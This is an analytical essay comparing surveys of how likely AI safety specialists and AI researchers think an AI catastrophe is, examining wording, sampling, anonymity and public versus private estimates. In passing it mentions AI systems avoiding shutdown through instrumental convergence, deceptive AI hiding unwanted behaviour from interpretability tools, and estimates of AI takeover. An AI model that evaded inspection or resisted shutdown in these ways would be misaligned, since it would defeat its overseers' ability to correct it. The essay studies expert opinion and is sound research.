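MIRI's answers differ clearly from the rest, but colleagues at other organizations also disagreed with each other. CHAI's 39% is the average of two answers, 15% and 63%. Answers to question 2 ranged from 10% to 56% at FHI and from 2% to 30% at OpenAI.

Although the respondents had thought about AI risk for a living, some of them for years, they attached many caveats to their answers. One had spent about three minutes on the questions, and another had not worked on AI for about four years. The CHAI respondent who gave 63% warned that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the number by tens of percentage points. The person who gave ranges, 10% to 50% for question 1 and 10% to 90% for question 2, called this a conscientious objection, because any single number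 would have been too unstable to mean much.

### The gap is larger than it looks

The mean answer to the 2020 question was 17 points lower than the mean for Bensinger's question 2, and the median was 20 points lower. The 2020 question should have drawn higher answers, because it covered misuse and war as well as misalignment. Anyone who believes misaligned AI has a 30% chance of ruining the future should put the chance of a catastrophe from AI of any kind at 30% or more.

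A rough correction for the difference in scope widens the gap further. The median respondent in 2020 gave half of the risk to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. Half of a 10% risk is 5%, compared with Bensinger's median of 30%. The means give about 10% to 12%, compared with 40%. This correction is inexact because people with high overall estimates may have given misalignment a larger share, and some of the "other scenarios" may have involved misaligned systems. It still suggests that the two surveys differed by a factor of about four to six on roughly the same question.

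### Different people

The share of MIRI staff among respondents is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people (19%) who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only one of the 43 (2%) who did so in the 2020 survey. Giving MIRI the same 2% weight in both surveys lowers the mean for question 2 among Bensinger's respondents with a named employer from 37% to 29%.

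Some of the people who left the employer field blank may also have worked at MIRI, so the strictest test removes them along with the five who named it. The remaining 22 respondents, all from other organisations, had a mean of about 28% and a median of 26%. MIRI staff may therefore account for much of the difference between the two means, but they explain little of the difference between the medians, which shrinks only from 20 points to 16.

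Chance could explain some of the remaining difference. If the 22 were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for their mean would be about 19% to 36%, which includes the 2020 survey's 23%. The interval for their median would be about 12% to 40%, which just excludes 10%. But they were not a random sample, and even identical results would be puzzling because the 2020 question was so much broader.

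The two surveys also invited different organisations, and only Bensinger's went to OpenAI and DeepMind. But OpenAI's respondents had the lowest mean in the table, so including them narrowed the gap between the surveys. Both surveys invited MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. In Bensinger's sample, the 16 people from the last three had a mean of 30% and a median of 25%.

A more promising explanation is that the 2020 survey invited some groups that the 2021 survey did not. Several of them, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked mainly on policy. In Bensinger's data, the ten respondents who had done only strategy or governance research had a median of about 17% on question 2, compared with 30% for the 22 who had done only technical research and did not name MIRI as their employer. A survey with more policy researchers would therefore tend to produce a lower figure,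 although ten respondents is a small sample.

This alone could explain the difference in the means. If half of the 2020 respondents came from organisations on both lists and had a mean of 30%, as in Bensinger's survey, the other half would need a mean of 16% to bring the overall mean down to 23%. Nobody can check this from the published results, because the organisers released no breakdown by employer.

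Bensinger suggested a subtler difference between the surveys. The 2020 sample might include somebody who worked mainly on biosecurity but had spent a day carefully estimating the risk from AI, while some of his own respondents might have worked on alignment for years without thinking much about forecasting. He called this a guess, and neither survey collected the information needed to test it.

### Different ways of asking

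Bensinger let respondents write any probability, while the 2020 survey gave them a menu of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a menu makes low answers seem normal to respondents. The low options also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%, although he doubted that the order mattered much.

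The results are compatible with his argument. Only nine of his 43 respondents gave 10% or less on question 2, whereas at least half of the 2020 respondents did so on their question. But differences between the two groups of respondents could produce the same pattern, and the menu can't have had an overwhelming influence. Its middle option was 20%, so respondents drawn to the middle of the list would have answered above the actual median. If the organisers used the same menu for the world without further safety work, the median there still reached 25%. They could have settled the matter by giving a random half of the respondents the menu and the other half an empty box.

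Respondents knew Bensinger's views, which might also have raised his numbers. Some may have moved their answers towards his high estimate to please him, or because they took it as a starting point. People who agreed with him may also have been more likely to reply, but there is little evidence of this. Five of the 27 people who named an employer were from MIRI, compared with the four or so expected if MIRI staff had replied at the same rate as everyone else. His influence on the answers is impossible to measure, because everyone in the survey knew who was asking.

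The remaining possible explanation for the gap is the wording. "Drastically less than it could have been" was meant to be equivalent to "existential catastrophe", but the organiser who released the 2020 estimates thought it sounded more likely. He also suspected that some of his own respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the survey defined it differently, and both effects would widen the gap.

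Bensinger's phrase also has no threshold for how much of the future's value must be lost. In the discussion of his results, he said that he would count a loss of 10% as an existential catastrophe. Another commenter pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where most of humanity's potential is gone. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he expected most catastrophes from AGI to destroy nearly all of the future's value, so the exact threshold would hardly matter. That is a reasonable assumption for someone with his views, but a respondent who expected a good future with serious flaws would have had to guess the threshold. One respondent who answered 20% to both questions complained about this. The respondent thought that a disaster that left the world worse than today was less than 20% likely, and that an excellent future that fell well short of its potential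 was more than 20% likely, and so chose a number in between.

Three other respondents gave a second number for question 2, based on a narrower or more literal reading. Their answers fell from 96% to 85%, from 56% to 38% and from 50% to 15%. Changing only the reading of the question thus shifted their answers by 11, 18 and 35 points, compared with an unexplained difference of 16 points between the medians. The three are not typical, since people who noticed an ambiguity were the most likely to comment on it. But their answers show that wording alone could produce a gap of this size if enough respondents had the same difficulty.

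Question 1 was even harder to interpret. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (Bensinger, 2021) invited forum readers to guess the results. One reader said that the note about the enormous research effort had completely changed how they understood the question and what they would answer. Another thought it strange, even with the note, to blame the lack of technical research in particular, because better government could also prevent a catastrophe.

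One reader wondered whether the people who gave the highest answers had misunderstood the question, assuming that AI systems would be misaligned and estimating only how bad the consequences would be. Another reader doubted this, because they knew at least one researcher who believed catastrophe was that likely.

### What an average from this period can bear

Several of these causes probably contributed to the difference. MIRI's larger share raised Bensinger's mean, the policy groups probably lowered the 2020 figures, and "drastically less" probably led to higher answers than "existential catastrophe". Nobody can say how much each contributed, because the two surveys differed in all these respects at once.

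Neither 10% nor 30% can stand for what AI safety researchers believed in 2020 or 2021. A writer could cite the lower figure to reassure readers or the higher one to alarm them, and would be quoting a genuine survey of the field either way. Alexander took the 2020 median to mean that most people working on alignment thought there was about a 10% chance that unaligned AI would cause human extinction, but the question also covered misuse, war and futures without extinction, and many respondents worked on governance.

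Some rougher conclusions hold despite the surveys' different designs. In both, at least half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or higher, and people who had studied the subject professionally disagreed enormously. Hardly anyone in Bensinger's survey considered the risk negligible, since the lowest answer to question 2 was 2%.

A median can also fall in a gap between two groups. Of the 22 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI, ten answered question 2 with 15% or less, eleven with 30% or more, and one with 22%. Nobody gave the median of 26%, which is halfway between 22% and 30%. One fewer reply from the lower group would have made the median 30%, and one fewer from the upper group would have made it 22%.

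The same problem affects any attempt to trace how opinion has changed since. A later survey with a median of 20% would be double the 2020 figure and two-thirds of the 2021 one, so it could look like a rise or a fall. Measuring a change would require asking the same people the same question twice, and Bensinger described his survey as a one-off.

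## What AI Impacts found among AI researchers at large

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI venues, few of whom work on safety. Their answers are a useful check on those of safety specialists, whose high risk estimates may partly reflect that people already worried about AI are more likely to go into safety work. Researchers in areas such as machine translation or robot vision mostly chose their field for other reasons.

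AI Impacts has run its survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results. AI Impacts describes the 2024 survey as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

### How the survey works

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes how AI Impacts recruited its newest sample. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

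AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Readers can therefore compare answers over time, which they can't do with the surveys of safety researchers. But each round has a new sample, so differences in the results can come from who was sampled rather than from changes in opinion.

AI Impacts also randomly varies the wording of its questions. Its 2023 survey had four questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, and everyone who finished the survey answered two of them, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One question had all respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three direct questions. The general version asked how likely AI progress was to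 lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other two asked about the same outcome happening within the next 100 years, or happening because humans were unable to control advanced AI systems.

The median was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the one about losing control. The general question includes catastrophes caused by loss of control, so its median should have been at least as high. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the difference probably came from the wording rather than their backgrounds. Naming a mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

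AI Impacts stresses that the median was at least 5% for every wording of the question, which is a fair summary. But these numbers are imprecise, since changing a few words can double the median even when the organisers assign people to the wordings at random. The gap between the 2020 and 2021 surveys of safety researchers is therefore not very surprising.

The dates that AI Impacts publishes depend on more analytical choices than its extinction estimates do. The main date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how an analyst then fits a continuous curve to each person's three points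 and combines everyone's curves into one. Both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 10%, the mean is 37% and the median is 10%, so an analyst who uses means will get a different combined curve, and often a different headline date, from one who uses medians.

### Who replies

A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results by the leader of AI Impacts, doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate was worth much. The reader argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

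AI Impacts tried to check whether some kinds of researchers were more likely to respond than others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about those groups, but it doesn't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. The organisers can find out where an invited researcher works or how often she is cited, but not how worried she is unless she replies. If worried professors and worried students were both twice as likely to answer as their unworried colleagues, professors and students could still respond at similar rates.

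The latest round had an even lower response rate, so the possible error is larger. Among those who answered, 51% put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. If only 25% of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the share among all the published AI researchers invited would be about 28%.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. They might expect powerful AI sooner, and either fear it or look forward to it more. It is therefore hard to say which direction the overall error would take.

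Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found that its median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of those companies do. If the companies' researchers agree with their leaders, including more of them would have made the survey's forecast dates earlier. But they may well disagree, because the leaders, unlike most of their staff, have a reason to impress investors.

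### From 2016 to 2024

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

The 2016 and 2022 medians come from the question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, and the 2024 median comes from the general extinction question. In 2023 both questions had a median of 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that another team, Zhang and colleagues, got a lower median of 2% with a similar question.

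The median doubled in 2024, but the mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so when about half of them give 10% or more, a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across the three direct questions.

Even the rise in the mean is uncertain. The 95% interval for the change would run from roughly zero to four points if individual answers had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points in both years and about half of the 2024 respondents saw the general version, as in 2023. AI researchers may have become somewhat more worried during 2024, but the survey doesn't show that their concern doubled.

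In 2024, 26% of respondents gave 25% or more, and high answers like these pulled the mean well above the median. The median of 10% matches the one from the August 2020 survey of safety researchers. That survey asked a broader question four years earlier, so the match proves little, but it counts against the idea that only people who have chosen to work on safety take the risk seriously.

The change in timelines is much larger. Between 2016 and 2022 the expected date of HLMI moved by only two years. It then moved by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and by another five in 2024. (The paper on the 2023 survey implies a date of 2060 for 2022, one year later than AI Impacts first announced, which makes the largest jump 13 years.)

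When AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation, the date is much later. In 2024 it was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. The two dates should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute.

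The gap between the two forecasts shrank from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in the 2023 survey, going by the dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Still, anyone who quotes 2042 as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to outperform them is choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. In 2022, AI Impacts itself called its headline date biased because it left out the question about occupations.

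Despite the worry about extinction, respondents were split on whether AI development should slow down. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. In 2023, 68% thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome.

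### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, seems to contradict the findings above. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question.

Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible, because people can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day. For example, a researcher might think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, probably decades from now, and a 95% chance of filling next year's election with fake videos. If a survey asks what worries her most, she may well write "misinformation", because it is nearly certain to happen soon. If all 4,000 researchers held her views, the average probability of extinction would be 10%, but it could be that nobody named extinction as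 their main worry.

Conversely, someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance could call it their main concern because so much is at stake. Unlike a probability estimate, a person's choice of main concern depends on how a problem compares with every other worry in probability, severity, timing and what they feel able to do about it.

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, respondents rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and they could express concern about as many as they liked. Of these respondents, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and about growing inequality. For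 powerful AI systems with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. Yet about half of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome a probability of at least 10%.

People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so it can miss beliefs they hold but rarely think about. Asking for a probability can lead people to form a belief they didn't have before. A researcher who has never considered extinction can still answer 5%, and her answer will count as much as that of someone who has studied the subject for years.

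These results are therefore good evidence that AI researchers are neither preoccupied with extinction (the 3%) nor dismissive of it (the 18% average). To learn how firmly they hold the beliefs behind the 18%, a survey organiser could ask the open question first, then ask the same people for a probability, and finally ask how long they had thought about it before that day.

### How well researchers know the arguments

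If many respondents have barely thought about the risk, some of their disagreement may come from differences in what they have read. To test this, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts which safety concepts they knew, which objections they found convincing and how they reacted to arguments for concern. He reported the results in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

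Field's respondents fell into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would do some of the same things to achieve them, such as avoid being switched off. This prediction is central to the argument that an AI system could be dangerous even if nobody designed it to be. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

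The correlation in Field's data between familiarity with safety concepts and concern about AI risk has two possible explanations. Reading more about the subject may make sceptics more concerned, or people who find it implausible may not bother to learn its vocabulary. Someone who reads one essay and dismisses it will look uninformed in the data, although he has in a sense considered the argument. A survey organiser could separate the two explanations by giving a random half of the respondents a short account of instrumental convergence before asking for their risk estimates. If unfamiliarity with the arguments keeps estimates low, the half who read the account should give higher ones.

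Familiarity also depends on what people take "AI safety" to mean. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, found that respondents rated themselves as moderately familiar with the concept on average. But the questionnaire described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. An engineer who tests whether a vision system still works in fog could reasonably claim to know a lot about safety in that sense without having heard of instrumental convergence.

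In 2016 AI Impacts showed its respondents an excerpt from an argument for concern about AI by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that if a system's objective omits something people care about, the system will often sacrifice that thing, sometimes to an extreme degree. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, about 70% of respondents thought he had identified at least a moderately important problem.

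Researchers were less convinced by the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. 29% thought the argument was more likely than not to be broadly correct, while half put its chances at 40% or lower. Researchers can therefore accept that there is a problem with objectives while rejecting one of the reasons safety specialists have given for its urgency.

### Support for safety research and respect for the people who do it

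In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. The share who wanted it to have a higher priority was 47% in 2016, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* later reported 68%, so most of the increase seems to have come before ChatGPT. The surveys had different samples and described safety somewhat differently, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

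Some of the 72% who agreed that there should be more safety research may still think little of the field and the people who work in it. Agreeing is easy, since hardly anyone wants AI to be less safe and the question doesn't say whose budget would pay for the research. A respondent who has the fog-testing engineer in mind may value that engineer's work but regard research on hypothetical superintelligent systems as a waste of talent.

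The 2016 survey provides the most direct evidence of such a gap. Although most respondents considered Russell's problem important, 63% said working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. The 2023 results were similar. Just over half of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems.

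This shows that people can approve of a research goal without putting it first. It is weaker evidence that they disrespect safety researchers. A respondent might admire safety researchers and still think they have started too early, because the systems they worry about don't exist yet and today's methods may not apply to those systems. That view was more natural in 2016 than it is now, and the newest answers date from December 2024, when AI agents could do far less on their own than they can today.

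None of these surveys asked respondents what they thought of safety researchers as scientists. Adding the question would help, but people may be too polite to answer frankly, even anonymously, so an experiment would be more convincing. AI Impacts could show each respondent the summary of a real safety paper and ask them to rate its quality from 1 to 10. A random half would see the name of a well-known AI safety organisation above the summary, and the rest would see the name of a university machine learning group. If the first half gave lower ratings, the name must have lowered them, because everything else would be the same. With a standard deviation of two points, about 250 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. The 2024 sample was three times that size.

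A low rating for the named organisation could reflect a low opinion of safety research or only of that organisation, so the experiment would need several names on each side. It would also need a second set of papers unrelated to safety, because machine learning researchers might trust universities more whatever the topic.

Support for the research itself is easier to test. An organiser could tell respondents how funding is now split among safety, new capabilities, applications and basic theory, then ask them to divide a fixed budget among the four. Those who want more safety research would have to decide which other areas should get less, and many of them work in those areas. If the 72% fell to 30%, the original figure would mostly have measured politeness towards a good cause. If it stayed near 72%, funders could take it as a real preference, and safety researchers who believe the rest of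 the field is against them would have reason to reconsider.

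## Whether anonymous risk estimates were higher than public ones

In 2021 Bensinger argued that many people in and around AI safety gave lower risk estimates in public than they privately believed, and he ran his survey that May partly to check this.

### Sounding like a crackpot

The argument began in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), in which Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. Bensinger thought this was far too low. He also believed he had seen effective altruists start with a sensible impression of the danger, worry that quoting 25% or 70% would make them look like crackpots, and find reasons to settle on 1% to 10%. This let them say that disaster was unlikely but still worth preventing, which sounded moderate.

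Some of his examples came from organisations. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe or existential catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next century at 1% to 10%. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. A lower bound like that can be honest, but readers remember the 10% without learning the writer's best guess.

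Bensinger suggested other motives for not stating high estimates publicly when he discussed his survey results. Researchers might worry that a high number would start a panic, which could speed up a race between developers or produce bad regulation, or they might only fear being accused of starting a panic. Stating an unusual view also creates work, because people ask for reasons and raise objections.

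People with these motives can understate their estimates or keep quiet. Their silence would make the public record as a whole too low even if every published number were honest. Bensinger initially guessed that silence mattered a lot, because optimists seemed more willing to publish numbers. Chance could have widened this gap if the first few people to publish happened to be optimists, since that would have encouraged other optimists and discouraged pessimists.

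One respondent to the August 2020 survey reported unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive within ten years during two conversations with people likely to be put off by high numbers. The same respondent believed the survey was anonymous but still felt uneasy about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, and gave the true numbers anyway. Others who felt the same unease may have rounded down. If so, anonymous surveys also understate private opinion, and comparing them with public statements would miss part of the gap between private and public estimates.

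Carlsmith said he had not deliberately shaded his estimate up or down, and noted that wanting to err on the side of caution could lead people to give higher numbers. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and ranged from 0.1% under optimistic assumptions to 40% under pessimistic ones. In 2022 he raised his original estimate of 5% to more than 10%. He may have been too timid the first time, or he may have changed his mind.

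### The survey against earlier estimates

Anonymous estimates can be compared with those that people published under their own names. Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, had announced a collection of such figures in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), drawn from an academic literature review and other sources. When Bensinger's results came out, Aird compared them with 14 earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Eleven were lower than the survey's figures, one was similar or slightly higher, and two were clearly higher. Aird was surprised that the survey's figures ranked so high. Most of the earlier estimates came from people at the organisations Bensinger had surveyed, so he expected the average of 44 of their colleagues to fall near the middle.

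Two of the 14 estimates came from anonymous surveys. Of the other 12, nine were below the median in Bensinger's survey. If named estimates and survey answers came from the same range of opinion, each named estimate would be about equally likely to fall above or below that median, and nine or more of the 12 would fall below it by chance about 7% of the time. This suggests that named estimates tended to be lower, but the 7% figure overstates the evidence. Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers. At least four of the nine lower estimates were also for narrower questions. For example, Carlsmith's covered only the period to 2070, and Rohin Shah's covered only AI systems that work against humans.

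Aird found a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower numbers than Bensinger's:

- Attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100.
- AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome.
- The August 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers had a median of 10%.

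If anonymity makes people more willing to give high estimates, these surveys should have produced high estimates too. Aird considered whether their low results were noise, but thought that explanation sounded like an excuse made up after the fact. Another participant replied that 2008 was a long time ago and that AI researchers in general reason differently from safety specialists. Both points are fair, which leaves the August 2020 survey as the main counterexample.

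The copy of Aird's (2020) database last updated in May 2020 has seven named estimates of the risk from AI, ranging from 0.05% to 50%. Counting ranges at their midpoints, their median is 10% and their mean is about 17%. The August 2020 survey had the same median and a mean of 23%, and its unusually broad question could easily account for the six-point difference. On this comparison, researchers were about as worried in public as in private. However, Bensinger's respondents who withheld their employer gave high answers, which is weak evidence that researchers were more worried in private.

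### A failed prediction and some low forecasts

In September 2017, before he saw any data, Bensinger wrote that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability of more than 10% to the future permanently losing a drastic amount of its value because researchers failed to solve some technical safety problem. He based this on private correspondence, so he was in effect claiming to know what people at these organisations thought but did not publish. When he repeated the prediction under Carlsmith's report, Shah offered to bet against it and doubted that it had been true even in 2017.

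The survey did not support Bensinger's claim. Of the 19 respondents who named one of these organisations as their employer and did technical or strategy research, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on question 1, roughly the condition in his written claim. Among the technical researchers, 10 of 15 did. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer such people only about 2% of the time. Bensinger reported the discrepancy himself. He attributed it partly to changes in the field since 2017, but accepted that it cast doubt on the original claim.

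The responses gave somewhat more support to his complaint about 80,000 Hours, whose range stopped at 10%. Of the 19 researchers, 11 gave estimates above that. But if all five MIRI respondents were among those 11, only six of the other 14 researchers gave more than 10%, so the range would not have been too low for most researchers outside MIRI.

Readers also tried to guess the results in advance, and *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* records several of their forecasts. Aird expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on question 1, but the actual figures were about 30% and 20%. He had expected MIRI's staff to average 40% and everyone else 7%, but MIRI's staff averaged 70% and the respondents who named another employer averaged 19%. He was right that MIRI's staff would give much higher estimates, but he underestimated the other group's average by an even larger factor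 than MIRI's. Another reader guessed about 20% for both questions, compared with actual means of 30% and 40%.

A third reader made a separate forecast for each employer, and the forecasts were too low on both questions for all five employers that had respondents. The largest error was for Open Philanthropy, whose staff averaged 35% on question 2 against a forecast of 8%. The reader admitted being "systematically wrong" and blamed a relatively optimistic view of the risk. A fourth person had predicted a median of 10% for question 1, but the actual median was 20%. This person's own answer was also 20%, and they later couldn't remember why they had predicted a lower median.

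The hypothesis predicts these misses, since people who follow a field mainly through its public statements would underestimate its private worries if those statements were too mild. But the forecasters may have relied on their own views. Aird gave question 1 only 4%. The forecasts could also have missed because the wording of Bensinger's survey, or the mix of people who replied, produced high answers, which would have nothing to do with candour. This seems likely, because Aird's working assumption was that researchers outside MIRI had a median estimate of 8% for the total risk from AI, close to the 10% in the August 2020 survey. His picture of the field may have been reasonable, and wrong mainly for the people who answered Bensinger's survey.

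### Private answers and open votes in 2026

CaML's polls, reported in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), offer a more recent comparison between private and public answers. The first round opened to everyone on 16 June and included claims that CaML wanted to use in its planning, such as that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. The second round opened on 30 July and is more useful here because a panel of 14 researchers had already answered most of its statements in private.

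One statement was that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. According to CaML, 84% of forum votes agreed. The panel was nearly split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. The forum was clearly more alarmed than the panel, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people soften their views in public.

This comparison depends on forum users knowing that their votes were public, and they had good reason to think they were. The first version of the forum's poll feature was anonymous, but Will Howard explains in a comment on *DIY debate week (April 28 - May 4th)* (2025) that the forum's team later made votes public because people would want to see the opinions of users they recognised and would take their own votes more seriously. *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature* describes how users vote by dragging their profile picture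 along a line, and any comment they leave shows how strongly they agreed or disagreed.

However, other users see the voter's account name, which may be a pseudonym. A user called CountZero registered 80% disagreement with the statement that research on s-risks was on track and added, "None of you have any idea what you're doing." This user did not seem worried about appearances. Forum votes therefore fall somewhere between private answers and signed ones, and where they fall varies by voter.

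A bigger difficulty is that the two groups were made up of different people. About half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering, and the forum voters' occupations are unknown. If researchers who study interpretability or work at AI companies see the tools as more promising than outsiders do, a panel with only a few of them would rate the tools lower even if everyone in both groups were candid.

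The numbers are also closer than they look. The 84% includes every "agree" vote, however weak, while +0.4 is an average of how strongly panellists agreed or disagreed. With 14 people and a standard deviation of 2.6, the 95% interval for the panel's average runs from about −1.1 to +1.9, so a somewhat different set of panellists could easily have leaned towards agreement. Some panellists also gave conditional answers. One thought that models would evade the tools only if developers trained hard against them or let AI systems train their successors.

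Unclear wording also made the polls harder to interpret. One reader told CaML that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the organisers defined their terms, and another voter substantially changed an answer after reading a comment on what a statement meant. Forum users could read such comments before voting and could also see which way the vote was going. The popular opinion on that forum may be that deceptive AI will outwit its inspectors, in which case public voting would push people towards the alarming answer.

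The statement about progress on s-risks is a slightly better test of candour, because people might hesitate to criticise their colleagues' work in public. The forum voters did not hesitate, and only three of 73 agreed that research was on track. The private panel also disagreed.

### High numbers under real names

Since Bensinger's survey, people have published much higher estimates under their own names. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, an incomplete list last edited in December 2023, includes 77% from Nate Soares, 80% from Andrew Critch and close to 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nine people on the list made their most recent estimate between 2021 and 2023. The table compares these nine estimates with the earlier named estimates and with three surveys, again using the midpoint of each range.

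| Estimates | Named | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people or teams in Aird's database, 2014–2020 | Yes | 10% | 17% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | No | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, question 2, May 2021 | No | 30% | 40% |
| Nine people in AI Impacts' list, 2021–2023 | Yes | 25% | 41% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | No | 25% | 34% |

The later named estimates are about as high as those in Bensinger's survey, even when MIRI staff are excluded. Without Soares and Yudkowsky, who both work at MIRI, the other seven people have a median of 22% and a mean of 28%. Bensinger's respondents who named another employer had a median of 26% and a mean of 28%. With so few people and such varied questions, figures this close are partly luck. Still, they give little support to the claim that researchers give lower risk estimates in public than in private.

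The rise in named estimates could mean that people stopped understating their risk estimates or that more pessimists started to publish. Only Buck Shlegeris appears in both the group of seven and the group of nine, and his estimate fell from 50% in 2020 to 25% in 2023. The rise therefore came from new people, which fits Bensinger's guess that pessimists were staying silent better than his suggestion that researchers were talking themselves into lower estimates. It might also reflect which estimates each list's compiler happened to find.

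In a recent example, the 59 Summit attendees whose answers the organisers published gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. When a reader asked Shlegeris for his own view in the comments on the results, he put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. His public estimate is higher than the private median, although it covers a much shorter period and a single cause.

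His answer also shows how much a risk estimate depends on which outcome it covers. Shlegeris mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Combined with Shlegeris's 35% estimate for a takeover in the next decade, this puts the chance of extinction following such a takeover at roughly 9%. He could truthfully have quoted either number, and a journalist could have called him an alarmist or a moderate depending on which he chose. At least one anonymous attendee made the same distinction, putting extinction below 10% but seeing a significant chance of disempowerment.

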